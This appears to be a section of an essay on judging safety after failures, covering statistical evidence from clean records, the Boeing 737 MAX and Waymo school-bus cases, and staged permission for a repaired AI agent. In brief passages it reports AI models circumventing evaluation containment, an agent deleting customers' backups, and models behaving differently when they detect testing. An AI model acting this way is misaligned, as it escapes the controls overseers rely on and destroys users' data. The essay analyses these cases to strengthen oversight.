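Herd and Heinemann chose this imbalance because a violation may need a quick response, but doing so meant giving up exact Bayesian updating. In an ordinary Bayesian count with a constant failure rate, the order of the results does not matter. With the penalty, two violations reduce belief more if they happened today than if they happened last month. The result is also no longer a probability that a reviewer can use in a risk calculation, and it depends on how many frames the monitor groups together and where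 the designers set the threshold.

The loss matters less if the system or its surroundings may have changed, because a risk estimate based on a plain count of successes and failures, which assumes a constant failure rate, would then be wrong too. The method works best as an alarm. A company could investigate when the belief drops, and still estimate the risk from the plain count.

### What a clean record cannot show

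In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing alone can't show that software meets the most demanding safety requirements. Aviation rules, for example, require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

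Self-driving cars face a similar problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than a target of one death per 100 million miles would need only 69 million miles, but would also need very good evidence for that 90%.

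A safety claim is easier to support if it covers only a limited period. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much longer a system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an acceptable level, and call this period the confidence horizon. Safe operation extends the horizon, but a growing fleet reaches it sooner. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same idea to new aircraft, which might make only about 1,000 test flights before they enter service. That is far too few to justify confidence in the safety of a whole fleet over its lifetime. It may be enough for the first six months with a few aircraft, if there is also good evidence from their development, and experience from those months then helps to justify the next six.

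The calculations above also treat each run as an independent trial, although failures often come in clusters. A car that meets a sudden storm may make several mistakes in a row. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. At the extreme, every run turns out like the first, and 3,000 clean runs provide no more evidence than one. In a less extreme case, an agent completes 3,000 runs for 30 customers, each of whom gives it the same job 100 times. If the runs for each customer nearly always turn out alike, the record is closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

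Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long clean record can eventually reduce it. A very long series of successes makes it more plausible that the results are correlated, and a system with correlated results can have a high failure rate without having failed yet. A reviewer should therefore ask how varied the runs were as well as how many there were.

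A record also describes only the conditions that produced it. Customers may start giving an agent harder jobs, attackers may learn a new method, and an AI model may behave differently in ordinary use than in what it identifies as a test. The company needs detailed logs to notice such changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. It found that if the log records failures without their type, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log cautiously.

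AI developers may also replace a model before it has much of a record. Suppose a developer claims that its agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. Under the rule of three, this claim requires 300,000 clean runs, which takes 300 days if the developer can check 1,000 runs a day. If the developer replaces the model after 90 days, it will have at most 90,000 clean runs, enough for a bound of 1 in 30,000, and must then decide how much of that record applies to the new model.

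The developer can't assume the new model is no worse, since Mythos 5 did far worse than older models in Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise. Results for parts that stay the same, such as the sandbox or a separate system that can stop the agent, are easier to carry over. Even these parts need new tests if the new model can do things the old one never tried.

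## Deciding what may run while trust is rebuilt

A developer that needs 300 days of clean runs to support its claim is unlikely to keep its system switched off for that long. Someone has to decide what the system may do in the meantime, usually within days of the failure and before anyone is sure of the cause.

### Four choices after a failure

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
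| Stop | Another failure could kill someone, the cause is uncertain, and users have an alternative | American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 |
| Restrict | The danger arises only in conditions that the operator can recognise and avoid | Waymo tightened the weather limits on its driverless taxis while it worked on a flooding fault |
| Continue with added protection | A separate safeguard would prevent the harm even if the repair failed | AECL fitted the Therac-25 with a circuit to cut the beam |
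| Continue as before | The failure discredited only a detail, or its harm is small and easy to undo | A company's AI agent put the wrong date on some internal reports |

The chance of another failure is hard to estimate because it depends on a repair that nobody has tested in use. It is easier to judge how bad another failure would be and whether anyone could undo the damage. Most stops are reversible. A hospital that switches off a radiation machine on Monday can switch it on again on Thursday, though some treatments will be delayed. A short stop is therefore a good default when a failure could be fatal, even if the system is probably safe, unless stopping could also kill people, as with an ambulance dispatch system.

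Restricting a system is usually less disruptive than stopping it, but a restriction works only if the operator knows where the danger is. After the Tyler overdoses, AECL told hospitals to disable one key on the Therac-25's keyboard, but the next overdose came from a fault unrelated to that key. Added protection has a similar weakness if it relies on the same assumption as the failed argument, as it did with the 737 MAX.

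### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle at which the wings met the air, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Flight-control software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. One bad sensor could trigger MCAS, and Boeing relied on pilots to notice and correct the error. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

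On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that listed nine possible signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which the movable tail surface tilts the aircraft without a command. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft, and its administrator later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, when many had already asked for information. Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020) reports that Canada was then the only country to require additional crew training.

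The aircraft was now flying under a revised safety argument, which depended on pilots responding correctly once they had read the directive. The original argument had also depended on pilots responding correctly, and a crew had just failed to save their aircraft.

On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be about 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life, even with the directive in force. It assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond properly. It also expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

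Fifteen crashes are a weaker case for grounding the aircraft than they may sound, because most of those 4,800 aircraft did not exist yet. If each of them flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. That is roughly 35 times the rate that aviation rules allow for a catastrophic failure, if each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. But about 300 aircraft flying for the eight months until July 2019 would fly only 200 aircraft-years, which gives a 2% chance of another crash before the fix. An official who believed that estimate could argue for waiting a few months.

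The weak point was the assumption about crews. If one crew in ten failed to respond properly, the same calculation would give a 19% chance of another crash, and if half failed, the chance would be 65%. There were good reasons to doubt the FAA's figure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told Congress that an MCAS fault gave pilots significantly different cues from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which slowed their diagnosis. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response time of four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about this test.

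Boeing told FlightGlobal that the FAA's review board had considered the directive and Boeing's own guidance sufficient until the new software was ready, and that Boeing's risk analysis agreed with the FAA's. That agreement would be reassuring only if Boeing had tested the assumption about crews separately. On 17 December Boeing also told the FAA that it had not redone its analysis of combined failures after changing MCAS during flight tests. Boeing maintained that this broke no rules, and the FAA agreed, but a missing analysis is still a reason to trust an argument less.

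Between the two crashes Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387 and putting more people at risk. In February 2019 FAA officials told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA completed a new risk estimate on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day.

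The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) says that the FAA, working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels, identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents. Boeing submitted a new design with two flight control computers working at the same time, which went through multiple tests of how the software handled failures. Before airlines could fly the aircraft again, they had to install software that compares the readings of both sensors and limits how often MCAS can act, and their pilots had to train in a simulator. The new argument still relied on competent pilots, but they should no longer have to rescue the aircraft because of a single bad sensor.

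Congress also ordered a review of how the FAA estimates such risks. An expert panel made 13 recommendations, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, but the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo driverless taxis stopped for school buses but drove on too early. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo blames an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software in some cars calculated that they were in the bus's way, so they moved off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between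 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. It continued as before, relying on a repair that was a few weeks old. A restriction would have lost Waymo a few hours of business on school days in one city. A failure could have killed a child, and in one of the Austin incidents a car had moved off while a student was crossing the street.

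The violations continued. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials had pointed to at least three after 17 November, and the district's count had reached 23 by January, according to Education Week (2026). One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. In a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even a software repair that worked perfectly might not have prevented this violation.

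In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

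Without that total, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much the repair helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next four, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to under 4. That would be some improvement, but far less than Waymo implied by refusing to restrict its service.

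Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and police do not cite every violation. For example, the first case Waymo attributed to the August software led to no citation.

A failed repair for school buses does not discredit everything Waymo says about safety. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* quotes the company's claim of a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes. That is Waymo's own figure, but its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million each week (NHTSA, 2025). The violations caused no known collisions, so they are only weak evidence against the crash record. The crash record is also weak evidence about how the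 cars handle school buses, because they drive very few of their miles near stopped ones and the first 100 million miles came before the August release.

Waymo was more cautious about freeways. In April and May 2026 its cars drove into closed construction zones, and after the May incidents it restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars entered closed lanes. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine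 Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo was right to restrict its service in May, but it lifted the restriction after a software update that did not fix the problem.

### Safeguards for the interim

An operator that keeps a system running should first look for safeguards that would work even if its engineers are completely wrong about the repair. Running an AI agent on a computer with no network connection meets this standard, but training the agent not to use the internet doesn't, because the training may be what failed.

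The operator can also limit the harm a bad repair could do, by running fewer copies or avoiding the most dangerous conditions. Boeing could have paused deliveries of the 737 MAX. Waymo tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it developed a repair to stop them driving into floodwater (NHTSA, 2026).

Permission to run should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it based on new evidence. Otherwise, temporary arrangements tend to continue until the permanent repair is ready, however late that is. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the MCAS changes might take "six weeks-ish". Six weeks later they were not ready, and the aircraft were still flying under the same directive. An expiry date in early January would have made the FAA decide again, this time with its own December estimate.

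The operator should also write down in advance which events will stop the system, because staff who have to decide during an incident can usually think of a reason to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June 2026, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Staff should be able to check a trigger quickly. "Any access to a system outside the test" is a better trigger than "any serious incident", because staff could disagree about what counts as serious.

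Finally, someone who did not work on the repair should be able to refuse a restart. OpenAI put mitigations in place on 5 and 6 July 2026 and resumed evaluations on 7 July, but from 8 July its models circumvented the containment again by a different route. An independent reviewer might not have foreseen that route, but could have asked who had looked for other routes and delayed the restart until someone had. The reviewer needs access to the evidence as well as the authority to refuse. The FAA had the authority to ground the 737 MAX in 2018, but the committee found no sign that the agency had seen the result of Boeing's simulator test.

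### Tying exposure to the evidence

Regulators sometimes let a system do more as its record grows. In California, a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Even if nothing went wrong in 50,000 miles, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 1 in 17,000 miles, so the number of vehicles should still grow slowly afterwards.

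The company whose AI agent deleted customers' backups repairs the agent, then runs it 500 times on copies of customers' data without a failure. It also starts keeping a second copy of every backup where the agent cannot reach it. In tests, one in 50 of these second copies is unusable. A manager responsible for customers' data limits the expected loss in each stage of live use to 0.06 backups, calculated at the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate.

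With 500 clean runs, that bound is 3/500, or 1 in 167. An agent at that bound would delete about three backups in another 500 runs, and the company would permanently lose about 3/50, or 0.06, backups on average. The agent may therefore do 500 live runs. If they are clean, the company has 1,000 clean runs and can allow 1,000 more.

| Clean runs so far | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Live runs allowed next | Live runs allowed without the second copies |
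|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 500 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 2,000 | 40 |

At the same level of risk, the company can go from 500 clean runs to 4,000 in three stages with the second copies, but would need more than a hundred stages without them. This protection allows fifty times as much use without any improvement in the agent.

Each stage's permission expires after 30 days or when the agent has used up its runs, whichever comes first. Any deletion that a customer did not request stops the agent, and only the manager can approve a restart. If staff notice the first deletion before the agent makes another, the expected loss in that stage falls to at most 0.02 of a backup. An agent that still fails once in 500 runs would have a 37% chance of completing the first live stage, but less than a 0.1% chance of completing all three.

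The scheme assumes that the early runs resemble the later ones. If the agent can tell that it is working on copies, or if the first live customers have unusually simple systems, the company should allow fewer runs than the table does.

### Whether a discount rewards concealment

If trust falls only when people hear about a failure, a company has a reason to keep failures quiet. Anthropic searched its own transcripts and published what it found, which gave its critics much of their material, while a rival that never searched would have had no such findings to publish.

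A company that reports no failures has not necessarily earned more trust than one that reports a failure. Suppose two companies each run an agent 3,000 times. The first checks every run and discloses the single failure it finds, so the 95% upper bound on its agent's failure rate is about 1 in 630. The second reports no failures but has checked only 60 runs, chosen at random, so its bound is 1 in 20. A reader should trust the first company's agent more. Customers and journalists may not do this calculation, so regulators should require companies to publish the number of runs they checked beside the number of failures.

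A company that hides a failure should lose more trust than one that discloses it, mainly because a lack of reported failures becomes weaker evidence that none occurred. If a company reports only one failure in ten, 3,000 runs with no reported failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The same correction applies to the company's other systems if the same people decide what to report.

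The larger discount should also discourage concealment, but only if hidden failures are likely to be discovered. Suppose disclosing a failure would lead to three months of restricted operation, and outsiders would have a 20% chance of discovering a hidden one. Disclosure is then the better choice only if the penalty for concealment is longer than 15 months. If the chance of discovery is only 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 12 years, which no regulator is likely to impose. Random audits and protection for employees who report problems would discourage concealment more than a harsher penalty would.

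Harsh penalties also give a company that has hidden a failure a reason to keep hiding it. A regulator can reduce this problem by treating a late confession more leniently than a failure that outsiders discover, though less leniently than prompt disclosure.

Operators who never checked their runs for failures are harder to judge, because they may have been careless without being dishonest. But if companies are penalized less for not checking than for disclosing a failure, they will learn not to check. An unexamined record should therefore count as no record, which leaves the operator at least as restricted as one that found a failure and reported it. Small companies that can't afford to check thousands of runs can still run their systems on a scale they can afford to check.

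Disclosure should improve a reader's opinion of the process that found the failure, especially if the company could easily have hidden it, but it should not cancel the discount. A company that reports a dangerous fault still has a system that was dangerous, and some companies might publish trivial failures to gain a reputation for candour.

### The harm done by stopping

Stopping a useful system can also hurt people. Suppose Waymo is right that its cars cause a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers over the same distance, and that its fleet causes one a week. If its passengers travelled the same distance with human drivers instead, a one-week stop would lead to four extra injury crashes. Human drivers also break the rules around school buses. On 12 January in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car.

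This is a good argument against taking every car off the road, but a much weaker one against a restriction. If keeping the cars off the road at the start and end of the school day in Austin removed 1% of the fleet's mileage, there would be about one extra injury crash every 25 weeks. The city would have to weigh that against the chance that a car would hit a child getting off a bus, an accident more likely to kill than the average injury crash. The two risks could be close, so a school district that asks for a restriction should also agree to review it when better figures are available.

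How much disruption stopping causes also depends on what the operator prepared beforehand. Waymo traced the school-bus fault to the August 2025 release. If it had kept the previous version ready, it might have been able to go back to it until it had tested the repair, though it would have lost any other improvements in the new release. Airlines could replace a few hundred grounded 737 MAXs with other aircraft, though at great expense. If users have no alternative, a complete stop may do more harm than a restricted service, and the operator should put its effort into protection that does not depend on the repair.

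The operator should not be the only one to estimate the harm of stopping its system, since it loses money whenever the system is idle. Its estimate may also depend on the claims that the failure has put in doubt. For instance, if a hospital's diagnostic software has missed several cancers, its developer can't use the old accuracy figures to show how many patients would suffer without it.
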